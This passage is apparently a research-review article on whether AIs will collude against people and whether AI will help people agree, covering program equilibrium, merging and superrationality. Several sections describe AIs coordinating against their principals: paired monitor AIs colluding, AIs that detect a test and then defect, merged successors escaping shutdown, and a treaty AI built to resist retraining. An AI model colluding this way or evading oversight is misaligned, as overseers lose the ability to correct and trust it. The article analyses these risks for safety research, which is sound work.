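# AI coordination ability: collusion among AIs and cooperation among people

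## Two expectations about AI and agreement

Advanced AI may change how easily AI systems, people, companies and states reach agreements, and how well they keep them. AI safety researchers, who study how AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it, have mostly treated agreement among AI systems as a danger, because several AIs with goals of their own might make a deal to act together against the people who run them. AI governance researchers, who study how laws and institutions could steer the technology, have taken more interest in agreement among people. AI might help negotiators find terms and help inspectors check that each side keeps them.

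Some people who fear advanced AI expect AIs to coordinate against people but doubt that AI will do much to help people agree. On its face, this combination is strange. Finding terms and keeping to them seem to be the same tasks whoever the parties are, so an AI that does them very well for its own ends ought to be able to do them for a client. Optimists who expect AI to broker treaties but dismiss the danger of collusion face the same difficulty in reverse.

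### Coordination, cooperation and collusion

*Coordination ability* is how easily and reliably a set of agents can find, agree on and keep to a joint plan. Game theorists often use "coordination" more narrowly, for cases where nobody gains by departing from the plan once it exists, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. They use *cooperation* for cases where each party must also give up a private gain for a joint one. Coordination ability covers both, and most agreements that matter need both.

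*Collusion* is coordination that is hidden from a third party or works against it. In this section, the colluders are mostly AIs and the third party is mostly the people they work for. Collusion takes the same skills as other coordination and differs only in how it relates to the third party. Two firms that jointly keep prices high have solved the same kind of problem as two states that jointly limit their arsenals, but customers call the first collusion because they pay the higher prices. So a developer who trains AIs to divide up a large programming job among themselves is also training much of the ability they would need to collude, though not necessarily the disposition to do so.

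AIs may coordinate with other AIs, people or states may use AI to help them reach and keep agreements with each other (*AI-assisted cooperation*), and people may make agreements with AIs as the other party. The two expectations concern the first two of these relations, but people often mix in arguments about the third.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A simple game has most of the features that make agreement hard. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table lists A's payoff first.

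| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting in either case, so defecting is A's *dominant strategy*, and the same is true for B. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

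A promise to cooperate doesn't change these numbers, but a penalty does. If a court fines every defector more than 2, a lone defector ends up with less than 3, and cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. If the court catches only half of all defectors, the fine has to exceed 4.

When no court can enforce a deal, much depends on trust and overheads. Suppose A keeps its word and expects B to do the same with probability *p*, and negotiating and policing the deal reduces A's payoff by *c*. A's expected payoff is then 3*p* − *c*, compared with 1 if both keep defecting, so the deal is worth making only if 3*p* − *c* > 1. If *c* is 0.5, A needs to be more than 50% confident in B. Better coordination ability means a higher *p*, a lower *c*, or both.

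Any of the three relations can take this form. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the *Virginia Law Review*, applied it to the third, between people and AIs. In their formal models, under today's law, humans and AIs with conflicting goals face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's dominant strategy is to disempower the other permanently. They propose giving AIs rights to make contracts and hold property, so that both sides have something to lose. This proposal for peace between people and AIs would leave open how well AIs coordinate among themselves and whether AI helps two governments reach an agreement.

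### Why people fail to agree

In *trade or merge?* (2008), Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes on decision theory, named three overheads that two companies face when they trade: bargaining, enforcing the contract, and missing opportunities because one side knows something the other does not. States face the same obstacles, usually without a court that has authority over them.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each. The stronger would win a war with probability 0.7, and a war would do each side damage worth 10. Fighting is then worth 60 to the stronger state (0.7 × 100 − 10) and 20 to the weaker (0.3 × 100 − 10). Any split that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80 is better than war for both. Wars happen anyway, and the example shows three ways a deal can fail.

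The first is *private information*. Suppose the stronger state has a secret weapon and knows that its real chance of winning is 0.95. It will accept nothing below 85. The weaker state still believes the chance is 0.7 and will concede at most 80, so they cannot agree, even though the weaker state would concede 85 if it knew the truth. Announcing the weapon would not be convincing, because a state without one would make the same announcement, and demonstrating it might help the other side to counter it. A similar problem affects attempts to limit AI itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that under a voluntary scheme for declaring AI chips, the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some.

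Bargaining takes time and effort even when everyone knows all the facts. Within the range from 60 to 80, every point that one state gains the other loses, so both have a reason to hold out. Bargaining is harder with more parties, because twenty parties form 190 pairs, and any pair could disagree.

A deal that would benefit both sides can also fail because one cannot trust the other to keep it later, which is called the *commitment problem*. Suppose the two states settle at 70, and the ceded land raises the stronger state's chance of winning any later war from 0.7 to 0.9. Next year the stronger state can demand at least 80, leaving the weaker state with at most 20, which is no more than it can expect from fighting now. A promise to stop at 70 would solve the problem if anything bound the stronger state to it.

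The hopes for AI match these obstacles fairly closely. In *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes using AI's ability to process data to make negotiations among many parties manageable. It also proposes secure AI intermediaries with which each side could share sensitive information without revealing it to the other. The commitment problem is the hardest of the three to fix with advice alone, because it needs monitoring and probably a penalty for breaking the deal.

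### The argument and its mirror image

The case for tying the two expectations together runs as follows.

1. Coordination ability is general.
2. It lowers the cost of agreement whoever the parties are.
3. People will have AIs with this ability working for them.
4. So whoever expects much of it on one side should expect much on the other.

Premise (1) has unexpected support from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the best-known pessimists about AI. He holds that the methods an AI finds for problems people want solved carry over readily to problems they would rather leave unsolved. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) compared this to driving, where no one can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. He was worried about useful skills turning dangerous, but skills should carry over in the other direction too. An AI that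 can reach terms with a rival AI has most of the skills it needs to find terms for two foreign ministries.

Premise (2) is weaker, because some of the methods that might let AIs trust each other are unavailable to people. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds, or jointly oversee the building of a third AI that both trust. People can do neither. If AI coordination depends on such methods, it makes agreement easier between AIs but not between people, unless people take part through *AI delegates*, AIs that negotiate or act for a particular person, firm or state.

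The argument therefore depends mainly on premise (3), specifically on the words "working for them". A delegate helps its principal only if it is a *faithful AI*, one that pursues what the person or body it works for wants, even when nobody is watching. People also have to use it. *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, a hopeful plan for improving society's decisions with AI, lists adoption among its main challenges and names international coordination as one of the areas where adoption could be hardest. Finally, the AIs have to be available at the right time. If only systems far beyond human level can make firm deals, that ability is no evidence that earlier, weaker systems will broker treaties.

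Even if all three premises hold, (4) allows a person to think collusion very likely and AI-assisted cooperation only fairly likely. But it rules out fearing collusion because AIs are very good at reaching agreement while ignoring that ability when estimating what AI could do for people.

The charge against optimists keeps the first two premises and turns the rest around.

1. Coordination ability is general.
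2. It lowers the cost of agreement whoever the parties are.
3. The AIs that work for rival people and states will have this ability, and will deal with each other.
4. So whoever expects them to broker great agreements between their principals should also expect them to be able to reach agreements at their principals' expense.

An AI that can keep two governments' secrets, find terms both would accept and check that both comply is also well equipped to agree with another AI on terms that suit neither government. The optimist can answer that an AI may be able to collude without wanting to. That is true, but it amounts to claiming that the AI will be faithful. Pessimists who reject premise (3) of the first argument usually do so because they expect the AI to be unfaithful. Both positions therefore depend on whether the AI will be faithful, which is unknown.

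In the *Sketches*, Forethought acknowledges that the same tools could also help companies fix prices, criminals organize and plotters stage coups. In these cases, people would be misusing tools that still serve their users faithfully. Collusion among the AI tools themselves is a different failure because the tools would no longer be faithful to their users.

### Who holds which pair

Yudkowsky and Soares certainly hold one of the two pessimistic expectations, that AIs will collude, and they seem to be the clearest holders of the pair. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects that if twenty superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, the natural outcome would be that they "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, another page of the book's supplement, he and Soares conclude that AIs clever enough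 to matter would probably collude, and that adding more AIs is unlikely to help someone who cannot get good work out of one.

They are much more hopeful about agreement among people. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) calls for a treaty that would gather the specialised chips used for large AIs into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. His precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in many respects despite their hostility. In *Are you just pessimistic?* he and Soares write that humanity can stop AI development in time. The treaty is compatible with Yudkowsky's earlier view, in *AGI Ruin*, that powerful actors who all hold back only postpone the danger, because he made an exception there for a complete halt to hardware and software progress across the whole Earth, and the treaty aims for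 roughly that.

The hope comes mostly from the payoffs, not from a high estimate of human coordination ability. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that a country that understood the threat would have no incentive to race ahead, because it would be racing towards its own destruction. In the game above, this replaces the lone defector's 5 with a 0, which makes cooperation the best answer to cooperation. The remaining task is to convince each side of the danger and assure it that the other has stopped. How reassuring this is depends on whether governments see the payoffs that way, and Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI and drafted a full agreement of this kind, accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

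Yudkowsky and MIRI reject fairly specific uses of AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky dismissed the idea that a weak AI could save the world by improving public debate, because this would not stop a rival laboratory from building something lethal months later. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) calls it unsound to align a superintelligence using unaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose goals differ from those their makers intended. Scher and colleagues allow that a very cautious attempt to automate alignment research might work, but judge it an irresponsible gamble. None of these objections concerns an AI that drafts treaty terms or reviews inspection records. One can only infer some doubt about those uses, on the grounds that a government that cannot trust an AI with alignment research has little reason to trust it with a treaty.

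The draft agreement also shows why AI's help matters so little to their plan. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (a measure of the total computation used) and monitor those above 10^22. They would check compliance through chip tracking, inspectors, intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers, and whistleblowers. They want the halt to come before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, so the AIs with the most coordination ability, which are the ones to fear, would not exist when states needed to agree. Existing systems would stay in use and could presumably help a little, but they are not especially good at agreement. The two pessimistic expectations are therefore consistent on this timetable.

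Other writers combine the two expectations differently. Dai suggested in *trade or merge?* that AIs might do better than companies by *merging*, which means jointly building or becoming one agent that pursues a compromise between their goals. In the online discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* he defended the idea against the objection that AIs may have no explicit goals to combine. The person who opened that discussion expected much less coordination, thinking that even near-copies of one AI might find cooperation hard and that most would end up working for some group of humans. Someone with that view can consistently expect both little collusion among AIs and little help from AI with cooperation among people.

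Forethought is hopeful about AI-assisted cooperation, and its paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools for deal-making before AI progress speeds up sharply. The same paper treats AI takeover as a serious risk, so Forethought doesn't fit neatly as the optimist in the mirror argument. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, has a different reason for hope. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he argued that if new technology multiplied the world's resources a thousandfold, cooperating would be a safer way to become better off than fighting over shares. Suppose two sides each hold half of all resources and value every doubling equally. Keeping half after a thousandfold increase would give each side about ten doublings, and seizing everything would add only one more. Like the argument that states would not race to their own destruction,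 this one relies on a change in payoffs, not in coordination ability. Drexler's newsletter, *AI Prospects*, also discusses the transparency that international agreements need.

The table sets these positions side by side. A dash attributes no view either way.

| | AIs coordinating against people | AI helping people to agree | People agreeing to halt AI without its help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Expected of superintelligences | Doubted as a way to stop rival developers | Possible and necessary |
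| Dai | AIs may merge where companies would trade | — | — |
| Forethought | AI takeover a serious risk | Expected, even from near-term AI | — |
| Drexler | — | Easier once technology brings abundance | — |
| AI Futures Project | One of two AIs behind a treaty is misaligned | AIs design the treaty's enforcer | — |

The last row refers to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group of that name. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* describes how, in this scenario, the leading AIs of the United States and China jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. Only one of the two designers is aligned with its makers. Their joint design is both AI-assisted cooperation and a bargain between AIs, and outside observers would find it hard to tell which of the two they were getting.

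## Agreement by reading code and by merging

Software could ease the commitment problem. A program does what its code specifies, and someone who has the code can check it before relying on the program. If two parties hand a decision to programs, and each program can read the other's code before it moves, "I will cooperate if you will" becomes an instruction that a computer carries out. A *program equilibrium* is a stable outcome of a game played this way. Two AIs could also go further and merge into one.

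### Programs that recognise a copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's text and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A pair of programs is an equilibrium if neither player could get more by changing only their own program.

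Tennenholtz's solution is a one-line program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit it, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If A submits anything else, the texts no longer match and B's program defects. A then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, both less than 3. In the ordinary game, A gains by defecting because B's move stays the same, but here any change to A's program makes B defect too. This works without a court to enforce the agreement, even if the players never meet again.

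Tennenholtz proved that the same trick can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if everyone else tried to punish it. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1. Suppose both programs prescribe that B always cooperates and A cooperates only 60% of the time. A then gets 3.8 on average and B gets 1.8. If B submits any other program, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Readable code can therefore enforce a deal, but it doesn't settle which deal the parties should make. Two AIs could still fail to agree because each held out for terms that favored it.

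Exact copying is also fragile. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch noted that adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code makes the other program defect. Two companies that wrote their programs separately would almost never produce identical code, so they would have to agree on the code in advance.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced comparing programs' texts with reasoning about their behaviour. Its program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

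It is much less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each needs a proof about the other, whose behaviour depends on a proof about the first. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, determines which one occurs. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P itself. Although one expects everything provable to be true, a consistent system can prove this about its own proofs only in special cases.

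Suppose two programmers have written FairBot differently. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The argument is as follows.

1. If A is provable, B is true, because FairBot 2 cooperates when it finds a proof of A. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and so is B.
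3. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.
5. Each program finds its proof and cooperates.

The two programs don't need to have identical code. Barasz and colleagues showed that they can be written in different languages and, within limits, can even use different proof systems. Real programs cannot search forever, but Critch proved a version of the theorem for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length.

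Whether the programs cooperate depends on what they try to prove. The logic treats "cooperate" and "defect" as interchangeable labels, so by the same argument, a program that cooperates *unless* it can prove that the other defects will defect against its own copy. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved, and checked by computer, that when this program meets one of FairBot's type, it cooperates and the FairBot-type program defects, which is the worst result for the cooperator. Two designers who both wanted cooperation could therefore get exploitation because one program requires proof before cooperating and the other requires proof before defecting.

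FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, scoring 3 when it could have scored 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore built PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate. So an AI delegate that cooperated with everyone would do badly among programs like PrudentBot.

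### Cooperation by simulation

Proving things about real software is hard. A more obvious plan is to run the other program and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, each has to run the other running it, and neither ever finishes. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Caspar Oesterheld (2018) found a simple fix. With a small probability *e*, his program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would act towards it and copies that move.

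When two such programs meet, the first probably simulates the second, the simulated second probably simulates the first, and so on. At each level, there is a chance *e* that the program cooperates without simulating, which ends the chain. Each program above it then copies that move, so both players cooperate. On average the chain has about 1/*e* levels, or 20 if *e* is 0.05.

A program that always defects gets 5 when its opponent cooperates blindly and 1 the rest of the time. With *e* = 0.05, it averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating. Defecting half the time does better than always defecting but still yields only about 2.34. With these payoffs, full cooperation is the best reply as long as *e* is no more than one third. Oesterheld's program loses little against a constant defector, getting 0.95 instead of 1. Lowering *e* to 0.01 would reduce that loss, but the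 chain would then have about 100 levels.

Oesterheld likens his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. His program gets the benefits of repetition in a game played only once. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs that simulate can cooperate with programs that look for proofs. A program that copies its opponent is easy to reason about, because it cooperates if the opponent does.

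The table shows how each program responds to four kinds of opponent.

| Program | Exact copy of itself | Same program, written differently | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's program | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Oesterheld's program, *e* = 0.05 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects 95% of the time |

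Simple simulation works poorly with more than two players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) pointed out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that each program in a three-player game must simulate two others, so every simulation starts 2 − 2*e* new ones on average. With *e* = 0.05, the average is 1.9, and the number of simulations grows exponentially. They therefore looked for more general programs. The simple version suits a deal between two AIs but would not work unchanged for a treaty with twenty parties.

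### What language models do with readable strategies

Until recently, almost no program could understand another's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's source code, but the three best ignored it and played at random. Language models have changed this because they can read both code and plain descriptions of a strategy.

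In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand strategic code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They removed the comments and replaced the class names so that models couldn't rely on telling names. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model they tried, was right 88% of the time, and 84.2% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are better read as a minimum for current models.

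In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents running on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pairing had ten runs of ten stages. At each stage, both agents could read their opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The new programs then played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or a game about collecting coins on a grid.

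All three types did best overall when paired with the honest agents. The other two exploited the honest agents, but only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which types would spread if successful types became more common. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on honest agents or on deceptive ones, depending on the starting mix.

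This is weaker evidence for program equilibrium than it may seem, because the agents had ten rounds in which to use ordinary reciprocity, and they did. Their programs inspected the opponent's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit for tat, which react to the opponent's moves and don't need access to its code. The experiment is fairly good evidence that models can read each other's strategies, but it doesn't show that they would use this ability to make a firm deal in a game played once.

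Glass tested something closer to that, using nine strategies, each written as a short text in ordinary English. In each encounter, one player had an endowment and could either split it equally with the other or keep all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' texts and decided which choice the strategy of the player with the endowment implied. Glass set the payoffs so that sharing raised the total and receiving one share made up for giving about five.

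The strategy that shares with exactly those players who would share with it scored highest. Always keeping everything came last because all seven conditional strategies refused to share with it, and always sharing came second to last. When the winning strategy met itself, sharing and keeping were both consistent with the text, as with two FairBots. The model chose sharing without needing Löb's theorem.

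However, Glass's design leaves out the main worry with real AIs, which is that a player could publish one strategy and follow another. Players cannot do this in Glass's design because the judging model carries out every strategy as written.

### Whether anyone can read a neural network

The most capable AIs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, so they contain no line such as "cooperate if the other does". The sceptic from the earlier online discussion compared AIs reading each other's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans, and thought it would take much better *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside a network. Some of the theorists agree. Cooper and colleagues write that proving anything about the output of a large network may be difficult or impossible.

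Duclaux and colleagues prove a precise version of the objection. Suppose each player can replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. Then the only stable outcomes, leaving aside those in which players choose programs at random, are those of the ordinary game without code-reading. If A's program and B's program cooperate, A can substitute a lookalike that defects. B's program receives the same information and makes the same move, so A gets 5 instead of 3. B can do the same, so cooperation collapses. By this result, access to all of a network's numbers doesn't help if a hidden intention to defect leaves no trace that the other side can recognise. A commenter on *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* similarly argued from experience that programmers constantly miss bugs, so they have good reason to think a program can look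 as if it will do one thing and then do another.

AIs may not need to read all of each other's code to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight programs and gave each one only a hint about its opponent, in the form of probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. A program cooperated if the total probability of opponents with which it would cooperate reached a threshold. With a threshold of 80% and hints that reflected how the programs behave, no equilibrium was fully cooperative when the hints removed less than 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent, and at 47% every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became stable and every simulated population reached it. With a threshold of 50%, hints that removed 14% of the uncertainty were enough, and full transparency was necessary only when the threshold was certainty.

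These numbers are for eight small hand-written programs, and Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains before the theory applies to large networks. The general lesson is more likely to carry over: partial knowledge can be enough for cooperation, which may appear rather suddenly once agents know slightly more about each other. Duclaux and colleagues take this as a warning, because in their main application the two programs are AIs that are supposed to check each other's work, so mutual cooperation means collusion. They suggest controlling how much such AIs can find out about each other.

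An AI could also get round the objection by simulating the other AI, because it can run a network without understanding it. But the sceptic replied that running a copy of another AI safely requires containing it, which is hard for AIs for the same reasons it is hard for people. The copy might also recognise that it is in a test. Oesterheld's program works only because the simulated opponent cannot tell the simulation from the real game. An opponent that can tell them apart will cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

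A third possibility is to have a program make the decision instead of the network. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models write their strategies as source code that other models could read and respond to. They report success in several simple coordination games and in a foraging task on a grid. The players' interests largely coincide in these games, so they had little reason to cheat. Still, the idea is sound for narrow decisions. If a short program decides whether to release a payment, the other side has to understand only that program, not the network that wrote it.

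Interpretability may also improve, and the effect would depend on who can use it. If nobody can read networks, this mechanism supports neither the fear of collusion nor the hope for AI-assisted cooperation. If people and AIs can both read them, people could vet their own delegates and notice when AIs were making secret deals. The fear is better founded than the hope under *asymmetric verification*, where AIs can check each other's intentions but people cannot. That could happen, for example, if only very capable AIs could do the analysis and people could not confirm what those AIs reported.

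### Merging

Dai's *trade or merge?* describes merging as a way for two AIs to agree without understanding each other's existing code. Companies that merge avoid some of the overheads of trading, but they take on more *agency costs*, because managers and employees have aims of their own and the merged company has to monitor and motivate them for as long as it exists.

Dai argued that AIs could avoid this problem. Two AIs would build a third that maximises a weighted average of their goals, and transfer all their information and property to it. They would have to check the new AI only once, while building it. To Dai, this seemed much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If he is right, AIs might keep merging until only one is left.

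The same weights can lead to different divisions of resources, depending on how each AI's satisfaction grows with the resources spent on its goal. Suppose the two AIs have 100 units of resources between them and give the first AI's goal a weight of 0.6 and the second's 0.4. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of resources, the new AI will spend 60 units on the first goal and 40 on the second. But if satisfaction is proportional to resources, each unit counts for 0.6 when spent on the first goal and 0.4 on the second, so the second goal gets nothing, which the second AI would never accept. The two could instead draw lots for which goal gets the larger weight, with a 60% chance for the first.

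Either way, the AIs still have to bargain over the weights or the odds. Merging mainly solves enforcement, because once the new AI holds all the resources, the old ones have none left to break the deal with.

Merging is also more complicated when the AIs have different beliefs. Dai suggested averaging their probabilities as well as their goals. But suppose one AI thinks an event is 80% likely and the other thinks it is 20% likely. Both may prefer a contract that favours the first AI's goal if the event happens and the second's if it does not, because each expects to win the bet. An AI built on those terms would change its priorities as events unfolded, rather than simply averaging the two AIs' goals and probabilities as Dai suggested.

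The most common objection is that AIs may have no explicit goals to average. Dai answered in the same online discussion that they could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values were a compromise. He also expected that AIs which kept improving themselves would probably end up with explicit goals, partly because such goals are harder for others to manipulate. He added that AIs with simple values would find negotiating and merging easier, which he considered bad news. An AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible can state its terms in a sentence, but an AI that faithfully represents human values can't, because those values are complicated and partly contradictory.

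A more serious difficulty is that checking a new AI is easy only for builders who know how to give an AI a chosen goal. At present, developers choose the training data and rewards but cannot be sure which goals result. Two AIs that relied on the same methods would have the same doubts about their joint successor. Merging therefore requires something close to a solution to the *alignment problem*, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its builders intend. If AIs found such a solution and shared it, people could use it to build faithful delegates, but unfaithful AIs would therefore have a reason not to share it.

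Dai returned to the subject in 2019 with *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. He argued that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. He also pointed to a problem for AI safety. Many researchers want AIs to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can shut them down or change how they work, but Dai argued that a corrigible AI might be unable to merge with one that is not.

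Suppose a company can shut down AI X, nobody can shut down AI Y, and the two are considering merging into a single successor. If the company could shut down the successor, merging would put everything Y owns under the control of people who do not share its goals. If the company could not, merging would move X's resources out of the company's reach, which a corrigible AI is supposed to avoid, so X would not merge. If merging is a large advantage, the AIs that people cannot control would then become more powerful relative to those they can control.

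This argument separates the two expectations more clearly than any other argument about merging, because the AIs that people could rely on would be the ones shut out of the strongest form of agreement. But X could still trade with Y, or make a conditional deal that its company approved. Dai also says that the trouble arises when AIs are not corrigible "in the same way", so two AIs whose owners agreed on joint control of the successor might be able to merge. The owners would have to choose how to share the off switch. If either could use it alone, the agreement would last only as long as both wanted it to. Requiring both owners' consent would make the agreement firm, but then neither could stop a malfunction alone.

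### What people could use

People have long made commitments that depend on what others do, and most such commitments can serve collusion as readily as cooperation. The paper *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives legal contracts and price-matching promises as examples. In a contract, each side binds itself on condition that the other does. In a price-matching promise, a shop commits to match any competitor's price. If every shop makes this promise, no shop can win business by charging less, so all of them can keep prices at the level a monopolist would choose.

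Individual people have no source code for others to inspect. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Oesterheld suggested that institutions come closer to having it. A government has a constitution and published laws, and a policy such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists works somewhat like a line of code. Another government can read all of this but cannot simulate the first government, and officials can interpret or ignore their own rules in ways that a program cannot.

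AI delegates could narrow the gap. In Oesterheld's example, a charity uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities, and publishes the code. Two charities could do this and make each gift depend on the other. Two states could, in principle, each submit a program to a computer that both trust, let each program examine the other, and accept the result. Language models would help by explaining the code in terms that ministers understand. AI could also help people use more familiar devices, such as contracts and mediators. In *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests for cooperation among AI agents, the agents propose contracts, or mediators to act for them, and vote on which proposal to adopt. People could follow the same procedure.

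Publishing a delegate's program may reveal what its owner would accept. In the earlier example of two states dividing a territory, the weaker state would concede up to 80 to avoid a war. If the stronger state could run the weaker state's delegate as often as it liked, it would soon discover this and demand 80. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* examines one possible remedy, in which agents commit to reveal private information only on certain conditions. This would suit delegates better than diplomats, who cannot easily prove that they have told everything or forget what they have learned.

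The hardest part to transfer is the link between a program's output and the action that follows. Tennenholtz assumed that the players' moves follow from their programs, and noted that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out those moves. Software can make payments or grant access to data by itself. With troops and factories, people have to act on the output, and a government can defect even after its program outputs "cooperate". Inspecting the delegate won't show the other side whether the government will obey it. A state could make its delegate more credible by giving up the power to overrule it, but that power also protects the state if the delegate turns out to be unfaithful.

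## Agreement between copies and similar reasoners

Reading each other's code and merging both require some contact between the parties, but two agents who reason alike might cooperate without any. If each knows that the other will work through the problem in the same way, each can predict the other's choice from its own. They would exchange no messages for anyone to intercept, so keeping the AIs apart would not be enough to prevent this kind of collusion.

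### Hofstadter's letter

Douglas Hofstadter, an AI researcher who wrote for *Scientific American*, tried the idea on people in 1983 and reprinted the results in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He asked twenty friends to play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in the table above, in dollars, and forbade them to consult each other. Each friend sent in a single choice, which was played against all nineteen others. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

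Hofstadter expected most of them to cooperate, for the following reasons.

1. All the players are rational and know this about each other.
2. If reasoning settles the question, it settles it in the same way for all of them, just as two pupils in different counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13.
3. So either all of them will cooperate or all of them will defect.
4. Each would rather have $57 than $19, so reasoning settles on cooperation.

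He called people *superrational* if they reason like this and rely on one another to do so.

Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and got $43 each. The six who cooperated got $15 each. One defector, Sidney Nagel, said that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed. Another, Scott Buresh, assumed that the others thought as he did. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, predicted that a third of the group would cooperate, and then defected because it paid about three times as much. His forecast was nearly perfect, but he didn't consider that his final decision was also evidence about theirs. The cooperators quoted in Hofstadter's account hadn't used Hofstadter's argument either. One had flipped a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector.

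Twenty friends of one man are a small sample, but their replies suggest that people rarely reason this way unprompted. Reasoning this way is also riskier in a large group. Bob Wolf, a mathematician and one of the friends, invented a game in which twenty people each decide whether to press a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses it, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. If each of the other nineteen independently holds back with probability *h*, holding back earns $1,000 × *h*^19 on average, which exceeds $100 only if *h* is above about 89%.

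Similarity between players can make their doubts worse. A player who feels a slight doubt will infer that the others feel it too, which is a reason for more doubt. Hofstadter called this *reverberant doubt* and thought clever people would be especially prone to it.

### The dispute over twins

Philosophers have a cleaner version of the problem, in which two psychological twins decide in separate rooms. Whether they should cooperate depends on what it means to choose well. According to *causal decision theory*, an agent should choose the act with the best effects. A causal decision theorist reasons that she can't change her twin's choice, and that defecting gives her a better outcome whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect.

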